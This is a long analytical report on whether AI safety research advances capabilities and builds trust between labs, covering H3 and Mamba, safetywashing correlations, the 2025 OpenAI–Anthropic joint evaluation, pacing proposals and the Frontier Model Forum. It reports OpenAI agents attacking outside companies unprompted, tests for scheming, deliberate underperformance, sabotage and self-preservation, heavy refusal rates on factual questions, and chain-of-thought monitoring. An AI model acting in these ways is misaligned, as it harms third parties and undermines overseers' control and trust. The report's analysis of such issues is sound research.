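But the reward for R1's reasoning came mostly from automatic checks, not human preferences. R1's training algorithm didn't come from safety research either, since it simplifies PPO, a general-purpose method OpenAI introduced in 2017. Researchers had also used reinforcement learning on smaller language systems, such as translation models, before anyone applied RLHF to them. RLHF probably made reasoning models easier to build, but training a model on problems with checkable answers is an obvious idea to anyone who has seen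 reinforcement learning master games.

### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

There is better documentation of how interpretability research influenced the design of new models. A transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a running memory of fixed size. If *u*ᵢ is the current input, *x*ᵢ the memory and *y*ᵢ the output, then

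*x*ᵢ = *Ax*ᵢ₋₁ + *Bu*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = *Cx*ᵢ + *Du*ᵢ

State space models worked well on audio but were worse than transformers at language. In December 2022, nine months after Anthropic's paper on induction heads, Fu, Dao and colleagues used two small tests to find out why, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They chose these tests because Anthropic's researchers had argued that the kind of ability being tested accounts for most in-context learning.

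In the induction head test, a model reads a string of symbols in which a special marker appears twice, and has to repeat the symbol that followed the marker the first time. Associative recall requires it to remember several pairs of symbols. For example, after reading "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", it should answer 2. The table gives the scores of two-layer models.

| Model | Induction head test | Associative recall |
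|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3, the new design | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could not reliably recall what came after a particular token or compare tokens across a text, so they built H3 to do both. One part of H3 stores the last few tokens, and another can store information for the rest of the text. H3 multiplies signals together to control what enters and leaves this long-term memory. To learn the pair "a 2", it stores the 2 in long-term memory because the previous token was "a". When "a" appears again, it retrieves the 2.

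H3 also did better than Gated State Spaces, an older design, on real text. The usual measure is perplexity, where a score of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. With about 125 million parameters, H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer. Both designs beat the transformer when combined with two attention layers, but H3 was then only slightly better than Gated State Spaces, at 19.6 compared with 19.8.

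In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues generalized H3's design and added harder versions of the tests, which they described as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity using 20 per cent less training computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its central operation ran 100 times faster than an optimized version of attention.

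Both teams therefore used Anthropic's research and said so, but they may not have needed it. Associative recall was an older test, which Fu and colleagues credited to a separate source, and their gates came from linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation and that other researchers had proposed in 2020. People working on state space models also knew that these models were worse at language. They might have found the reason without Anthropic, though perhaps not as quickly.

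The influence continued in Mamba, a more successful design from December 2023. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) used induction heads as one of two examples of what earlier state space models did badly. Those models update their memory by the same rule whatever the input, so they can't selectively keep a name and ignore filler. Mamba calculates part of the rule from the current token. Its basic block combines H3's design with a standard part of the transformer. Tri Dao had also worked on H3 and Hyena. A Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

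A survey of these designs, *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), credits H3 as the first to close most of the gap with attention. It also traces Mamba's efficient use of hardware to software released with H3. That software was ordinary engineering and did not draw on interpretability.

Researchers still use the recall test. *MDN* (2026) calls a version with several questions per text "highly predictive of language modeling performance" and compares its own design with KDA, a Moonshot design optimized for such recall. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) uses the same version to compare kinds of linear attention. Companies have also released hybrid models, including IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, which combine Mamba layers with attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrid models the attention layers look up information, while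 the layers that need less compute help determine what to look for.

This is the clearest case of interpretability research advancing capabilities, though the effect was probably modest. Anthropic's paper helped designers choose what to test. It did not explain how to build H3, and Mamba and the hybrids needed many further ideas.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

H3 worried some safety researchers and helped prompt *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan. They wrote that such research could advance capabilities by directly revealing a better design, inspiring someone else to look for one, or giving developers tools that speed up their experiments. They knew of no case in which an attempt to make a network more interpretable had also made it more capable, but they knew of two capability papers whose authors confirmed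 that the induction-head research was a core motivation.

This short record was only partly reassuring. Hobbhahn and Chan thought interpretability might have done little for capabilities because it was not yet good enough to be of much use to anyone. Better tools would probably help both safety and capabilities. They also expected a few findings to matter far more than the rest, in which case several harmless publications would be weak evidence that the next one is safe.

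Hobbhahn and Chan still saw a strong case for publishing in general. Alignment probably needs many people building on each other's results, criticism from outsiders improves the work, and newcomers need publications to get jobs. They therefore recommended deciding case by case. A researcher who finds another circuit in a neural network can publish it widely, but one with a basic insight into how networks learn should first show it to a few trusted people. A middle option is to post on an alignment forum, which reaches fewer capability researchers than a conference paper does, unless the post spreads on social media.

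The researchers whose opinions they collected disagreed:

- Neel Nanda thought that the choice of research mattered more than the decision to publish. Work that would do harm if published was mostly not worth doing, and secrecy could stunt a young field.
- Stephen Casper pointed out that techniques for making networks interpretable often reduce their performance, which makes the results safer to publish.
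- Lucius Bushnaq expected that anyone who understood models well enough to align them would also know how to make them much more capable. He wanted researchers to set up ways of sharing findings confidentially before they needed them.

A reply to Hobbhahn and Chan's post questioned whether interpretability needed its own rule. Anyone who strongly suspects that a result will advance capabilities has a reason to hold it back, whatever the field.

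Conjecture, an alignment company in London, had already adopted a stricter approach. Its internal policy, which it published in 2022, classed each project as secret, private or public, so that staff would know who was allowed to hear about it. Conjecture wanted to avoid giving other developers ideas that would speed up AI. A policy like this protects against rare but important leaks, but outsiders can't check private work, build on it, or tell whether it contained anything dangerous.

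*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, also discussed H3. The post took the downsides of publishing more seriously because of H3, but doubted that this type of design would become the state of the art. Chan replied that he knew of no interpretability-inspired advance that had lasted in the best models. Mamba hybrids have since made H3's influence look more durable. The leading American labs rarely describe their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether their best models use anything similar.

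Another commenter on the case study thought the whole field did more harm than good. The commenter argued that improving capabilities is easier than alignment and far more people work on it, so any finding that helps with both will be used more for capabilities. The commenter wanted researchers to study narrower questions, such as how models represent values. But, as a reply pointed out, one more way to improve capabilities may add little if many already exist, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be very valuable.

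Chris Potts of Stanford uses similar evidence to defend interpretability in *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research*, arguing that close study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements in models. He counts informal analysis by model builders as interpretability, though much of it was not safety research. His examples therefore show that understanding a model can help people improve it, but not that the improvements came from safety teams.

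### Safety tests that measure capability

RLHF and H3 are single cases, chosen because people noticed them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a general pattern by asking whether models that score well on safety tests are simply the more capable ones. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability advances as safety progress.

They started with 26 chat models and 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Using principal component analysis, they found the weighted combination of test scores along which the models differed most. This one number, the capabilities score, accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then compared how the models ranked on capability and on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation:

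1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The two ranks differ by one place for four of the models, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80 per cent. A result near 100 per cent means the two tests rank the models almost identically, and a negative result means more capable models tend to be less safe.

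| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
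| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they studied were closely tied to capability. On average, two ordinary capability tests had a correlation of 67.5 per cent, so the first four safety tests in the table were at least as closely tied to capability as many capability tests are. Similar-sounding tests could give opposite results. For example, more capable models knew more about ethics but were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

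How researchers calculate a score can matter as much as the subject they study. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, where lower is better, adds the calibration error to a second term. When a model's stated confidence *c* is correct, that term is *c*(1 − *c*). A model that is 50 per cent sure and right half the time scores 0.25, while one that is 90 per cent sure and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores better only because it is more accurate. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

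RLHF trains models to give answers that people prefer, and MT-Bench scores rise with capability, so sharing a better way to raise those scores would probably improve a rival's product too. Sharing a better defense against jailbreaks is less likely to do so. Ren and colleagues were especially critical of research on scalable oversight, arguing that much of it had turned into ways of getting better answers to mathematics and other test questions.

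A correlation between safety and capability across models does not show how a given safety method affects capability. Newer cars are often both faster and safer than older ones, but a seat belt doesn't make a car faster. Researchers could isolate the effect of each method by applying it to the same model and measuring safety and capability before and after. Ren and colleagues considered this but thought researchers would drop the practice once a test became popular, since using a more capable model is an easy way to get a higher score.

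The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, before reasoning models became common. Ren and colleagues recommended repeating the measurements as training methods change. They did not cover interpretability, because it had no well-established tests. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety test good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one. Their main recommendation was that anyone who introduces a safety test should report this correlation.

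### When the rivals are states

A company that shares research mainly risks losing customers to a competitor, while a government also has to consider military power, secrets unrelated to AI, and sabotage. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines four risks of cooperation. Joint research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than one's own side, reveal sensitive information, or give a hostile partner an opportunity to do damage. The paper gives RLHF as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance.

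They then assessed these risks in four areas of research:

| Area | Example | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors could learn about a data center's hardware and security, and a partner could hide a backdoor in the method |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country could shape the standard to suit its own industry |
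| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A partner could use it for capability research or tamper with it |
| Evaluations | Testing models for dangerous abilities | The tests could reveal secrets about weapons or ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification usually confirms a claim about a system without improving it, and protocols mostly record what all sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues did not advise against cooperating on the other two areas. Shared software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect, reveals little sensitive information, and sharing a test for false or biased statements is much less risky than sharing one for hacking.

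Sharing testing methods can spread capabilities because testers try to get a model's best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers find out what it can do, but it also improves the model's answers on many tasks, and some developers now include it in their reasoning models' standing instructions. A government that shared a better technique for drawing out a model's hacking skills would also give its rival those skills.

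The researchers did not measure any leaks, so these assessments rest on their judgment. There is a precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An AI safety method that changes how a company trains its best model is harder to explain without revealing how that model is made.

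Governments also have limited control over what reaches their rivals. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner for American AI safety researchers.

Openness can even make cooperation on verification safer. A country could secretly weaken a verification method it helped design, then use the flaw to fake compliance with an agreement. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these methods in public and paying people who find flaws, so that each side is more likely to catch the other's backdoors.

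## Whether sharing built trust between labs

Labs can share research without trusting each other. Google and DeepSeek borrowed constitutional AI from Anthropic, but they could test the method themselves, so they did not have to trust Anthropic's intentions.

In the game Askell and colleagues described, a company's trust in its rival is how likely it thinks the rival is to be careful too. Nobody can observe this belief directly, and executives may have reasons to overstate it, so a lab's conduct is better evidence than its statements. A lab shows some trust when it gives a competitor access that the competitor could abuse. It shows more when it accepts and acts on the competitor's findings about the lab's models, especially unwelcome findings. It shows the most when it takes a risk that benefits it only if the competitor holds back, such as delaying a model in the belief that the competitor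 will delay too.

### The joint evaluation of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of its kind between labs. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which then powered ChatGPT.

Neither lab had to give away much, since the models were already on sale and OpenAI ran its tests through Anthropic's public interface for developers. Their main concession was to relax some of the safeguards that operate outside the model, which would have interfered with the tests. Each lab therefore let a competitor see behavior that ordinary customers might not see.

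OpenAI tested whether a model puts its developer's instructions above a user's, whether it resists jailbreaks, whether it makes up facts, and whether it schemes, for example by lying or deliberately underperforming. Anthropic tested for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily), help with misuse, sabotage and self-preservation, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

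The tests of made-up facts showed how differently the two labs had trained their models. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions. In one test, which asked short factual questions and did not let the models search the web, refusals depended heavily on the subject:

| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| History questions refused | 33% | 33% |
| Entertainment and music questions refused | 62% | 81% |
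| Entertainment and music answers that were correct | 50% | 25% |

Out of 100 music questions, Opus 4 would answer 38 and get about 19 right, while Sonnet 4 would answer 19 and get about 5 right. OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, so they gave more correct answers and many more wrong ones. o3 had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers as the two Claude models. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made up more.

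Each lab published results that favored its competitor. Anthropic found o3 the best behaved of the OpenAI models, and every model from either lab except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models did slightly better than o3 when a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions. It pointed out that its testers had written those requests to defeat OpenAI's own models, so the comparison was not quite fair.

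The Claude models were generally less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. But OpenAI's staff read the conversations and found that the automatic grader had marked some careful answers as failures, more often for Claude. OpenAI published this finding too, although the errors had made its competitor look worse.

There is less evidence that either lab changed course because of what the other found. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results generally matched its existing priorities. By then, it had already released GPT-5, which it said was less sycophantic and made up fewer facts. Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew, and accepting such findings takes little trust.

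Both labs also warned against reading too much into the results. OpenAI wrote that each lab knew its own models better and had different access to them, so exact comparisons were impossible. It had also designed the tests to be difficult, and the results did not represent ordinary use. Anthropic cautioned that it had not meant to recreate real use, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025).

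Each lab was about to publish findings about the other, so a lab that treated its competitor unfairly could expect the same in return. With that protection, two companies can make such an exchange while remaining quite suspicious of each other.

Anthropic was still suspicious of OpenAI on commercial matters. In early August 2025, about four weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service. OpenAI's researchers could no longer use Claude to write code, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

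Anthropic later restricted the use of Claude Fable 5 for developing frontier AI. It feared helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). The restriction reflected distrust of other developers' safety practices, after Anthropic had spent years publishing methods for improving them.

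Labs have kept testing each other's models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, as well as its own, in simulations designed to draw out harmful behavior. But anyone can test a released model without its maker's agreement, so this is weaker evidence of trust than the 2025 exchange, in which Anthropic and OpenAI both relaxed safeguards and published together.

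### Joint statements

In July 2025, a few weeks before the joint evaluation, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A chain of thought is a model's written reasoning, which people or other models can read for signs of bad intentions. The researchers warned that this way of checking models could easily disappear as training methods changed. They asked developers to measure how well others could monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

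Signing this paper required very little of the labs, because it recommended that developers consider something without binding them to do it. The initiative also came partly from outside the competing companies. Two of the paper's lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, started the initiative before they joined OpenAI, as they recall in the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026). Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for several labs.

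At OpenAI, Balesni went on to coordinate work between companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Such a commitment would be much better evidence of trust than the paper, because a lab that gave up a more efficient but unreadable design would fall behind if a competitor adopted it.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a larger statement, followed in July. In this short petition, employees of the leading AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow that progress.

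A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories:

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The total later reached 1,386. The early signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the protest was not limited to junior staff. But 267 of the 1,134 signed anonymously, and almost half of the total came from one company.

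The petition shows that people at rival labs agreed about a danger but felt they could not rely much on each other, since the signatories wrote that competitive pressure kept each company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, so OpenAI's employees, at least, were hardly defying their employer by signing it.

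### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the petition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they made models more capable. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked outside companies that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

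Amodei treated the attack as a shared problem rather than OpenAI's failure. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every company should act as if this one had happened to it.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. He wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies would need the government's help for legal reasons.

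Outside evaluators can partly replace trust. In the invented example used earlier, a careful company got 10 if its rival was also careful and 0 if not, while a careless company got 8 if its rival was careful and 4 if not. Being careful was therefore the better choice only if the company thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If evaluators inside the rival caught half of its breaches early enough for the first company to respond in kind and get 4 instead of 0, being careful alone would be worth 2 on average, and the required probability would fall to one half. If they caught every breach, the company would lose nothing on average by being careful, however little it trusted its rival.

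Altman answered in a post the same day: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). He promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. He later said that focusing on safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala) describes a longer statement in which he supported shared standards but warned against concentrating control of AI in a few hands.

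Others thought Amodei was trying to do that. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that the essay made a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power with Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, endorsed the essay, but Anthropic is a major customer for his data centers.

Karpf (2026) made a more careful objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He agreed that commercial pressure made AI more dangerous but doubted that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

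The critics were right that a slowdown could benefit the leader. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. But a company can have both selfish and sincere reasons for the same proposal, and an essay can't show which mattered more. The two companies' later actions are better evidence.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that their access fell short of what Altman had promised. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November, as Amodei reported in a second essay.

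In that essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These measures required a sacrifice from Anthropic, so they are better evidence of sincerity than the September essay, but they are not evidence that it trusted its competitors. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic did not make the delay conditional on what OpenAI or Google did.

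On the same day, Altman called for limits on how much smarter than people AI could become. The two companies agreed that there should be limits, but not yet on what they should be. Altman has also described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry has discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that all the leading developers would struggle to agree on one of them. The labs' talks that year about a standards body faced the same conflict of interests.

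### Zarkesh's argument that example needs trust

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until around the end of August 2026 and led a team that built research infrastructure. In November 2026, he argued in an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), that Anthropic's suspicion of its competitors was undermining its influence on them. When a lab has alienated the people it wants to influence, he wrote, "it is difficult to lead them by example" (quoted in EconoTimes).

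Zarkesh traced the suspicion to Anthropic's justification for building frontier models, which is partly that it can't trust others to lead. If its staff came to think better of OpenAI, they would find it harder to justify speeding up the race themselves. The company therefore has a reason to keep a low opinion of its rivals, and so do employees who want to believe that their work does good. Zarkesh thought he had reasoned this way himself without fully noticing until he left.

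Zarkesh gave OpenAI credit for publishing figures in November 2026 on how well its successive models predict text. These figures reveal how fast its underlying technology is improving. Labs guard such figures closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Zarkesh called the disclosure "a true olive branch". No other act in the record comes as close to a lab making itself vulnerable to its competitors, who could use the figures to judge how far ahead or behind they were. But Zarkesh conceded that OpenAI might prefer limits based on this measure because they would suit its position.

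He also thought outside evaluators could not remove the need for trust. Any agreement to slow down would be ambiguous in places, so each lab would have to trust that the others were trying to follow its intent. In the worked example, evaluators would never catch every breach, because the labs would disagree about what counts as one. Any proposed limit would face reasonable objections, and Anthropic might struggle to tell its honest objections from its commercial ones.

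According to 凤凰网's Chinese report on the letter, *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), Zarkesh criticized Amodei for giving an important OpenAI safety disclosure only one sentence, and wished that he and Altman would talk more.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defended the strategy that Zarkesh was attacking, though it was not written as a reply. In this strategy, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and competition gives them a reason to match its practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few recruits had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice.

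A company that is losing recruits will copy whatever attracts them, even from a rival it dislikes, so practices can spread this way without trust between labs. Amodei's evidence for this is his own impression, but Meta's use of Anthropic's data and DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI also suggest that methods can spread between companies with no particular goodwill toward each other.

Zarkesh's argument is stronger when applied to restraint. A company can benefit from adopting a training method that works, or copying a policy that recruits like, whatever its competitors do, but the value of slowing down depends on whether others slow down too. Evidence that Anthropic's publications spread safety methods therefore doesn't show that the publications made it easier for labs to agree on pacing.

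His letter is limited evidence because he worked at only one of the companies, and his account of the others comes from hundreds of conversations after he left. He also praised Anthropic's research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices. Still, if years of open publication had built much trust between Anthropic and OpenAI, a former team leader would probably have found more of it inside Anthropic.

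### Whether the trust came before the sharing

Many of the researchers who shared work across companies already knew each other. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, three of whom signed *Pacing the Frontier* ten years later: Amodei and Olah at Anthropic, and Schulman at the startup Thinking Machines. Researchers also kept moving between labs. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, and in early 2026 the Anthropic safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro became OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, according to VKTR's *A World in Peril*.

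Researchers who write a paper together may trust each other more afterward, but they may also have chosen to work together because they already trusted each other. Labs that shared research without such ties would be a better test. Chinese and American labs come closest, since they have used each other's published methods and models for years. Amodei still insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and Zarkesh describes Anthropic's attitude to China as hawkish. The rivalry between the two governments complicates the comparison, but there is no sign in it that reading each other's papers created trust.

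Knowing each other has not been enough to build trust between the labs' leaders either. Anthropic's founders had worked closely with OpenAI's leaders and left because they thought the company took safety too lightly. Zarkesh accepts that this history explains some of Anthropic's distrust.

Trust between employees seems to have grown more than trust between their companies. In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter supporting Anthropic. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, which would work "if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They wanted staff at each company to know what the others would do. In the terms of the game, the letter raised *p* directly, without any shared research.

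Employees can also influence what their companies agree to. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that any deal between the companies would have to satisfy leading researchers, because they are so scarce.

But employers decide how much contact their staff may have with outsiders. OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang in October 2026, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues denied going beyond their jobs. Balesni wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that senior people at OpenAI had supported his work with other companies. Whichever account is right, OpenAI lost the person who was coordinating the commitments on readable reasoning, and the three worried that their former colleagues would now be afraid to work as openly with outsiders.

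## Sharing among members only, and the limits set by antitrust law

Some safety information is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish, so researchers who work with other labs have to know what they may share and with whom.

If a lab finds a series of questions that gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the same questions may well work on a competitor's model, since the labs train their models in similar ways. Publishing the questions would alert every competitor at once, but it would also give attackers the method before anyone had blocked it. Software researchers often deal with this problem by reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishing the details later. That works less well for open-weight models, because their makers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

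Other information would reveal business secrets. A full report of an incident might identify a customer, show how the lab's monitoring works or disclose what an unreleased model can do. A lab may still be willing to share the report with a few competitors who promise to keep it confidential, especially if they report their own incidents in return.

By December 2026, research at OpenAI and Anthropic had uncovered weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The findings were too sensitive to publish, but the companies had told the American government about them. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, the companies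 did not announce a pause. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

These findings were threat information from capability research rather than safety research. The joint statement shows that two competitors coordinated what they told the public, but they may not have given each other their technical results, since each could have reported to the government separately.

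### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum gives some labs a permanent way to exchange warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup or smaller company is a member.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse a model or gain unauthorized access to it, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A member can therefore warn the others about a jailbreak without publishing it. Most of this is threat information, though a new way of testing for a dangerous capability would also count as safety research.

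An agreement like this can bind its members to confidentiality, but they are still subject to antitrust law because companies can't exempt themselves from it by contract.

### Sharing information about copied models

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and labs often do it with their own models. It is adversarial when a competitor does it secretly and in violation of the owner's terms of service. The competitor opens many accounts, sends questions chosen to draw out a particular skill, and trains its own model to give similar answers.

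One lab may have trouble detecting this kind of copying by itself. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which could pass for an ordinary customer's use. The pattern appears only when somebody compares the accounts, and a copier who splits them evenly among three companies leaves each with a third of the evidence.

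According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thinks companies could usefully share signs that identify an account, the networks it connects from, its behavior and "hashed prompts". A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two labs can compare codes to learn that they received the same prompt without showing each other their customers' messages. But with an ordinary hash, changing a single word produces a completely different code, so a copier can avoid a match by rewording each prompt.

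The companies shared threat information, but much of the purpose was commercial defense. Copying lets a competitor sell similar abilities without paying for the original research. The safety argument is that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and if its maker releases the weights, nobody can monitor how people use it. Copying also gives defenders less time to prepare. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months.

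Just Security says American companies are not collaborating to stop distillation, which seems to contradict the April report. Meserole's testimony explains most of the difference. He said antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

### The planned standards body

By September 2026, three of the Forum's members, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were also discussing common rules. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks had begun before Amodei's essay of 12 September. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

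Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively called their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes its expected work as setting standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody had said how the body would enforce its standards.

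The model was FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. But FINRA works under a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it. The nuclear industry's institute also had the backing of a regulator. The labs had wanted federal oversight too, but lost that option when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without it.

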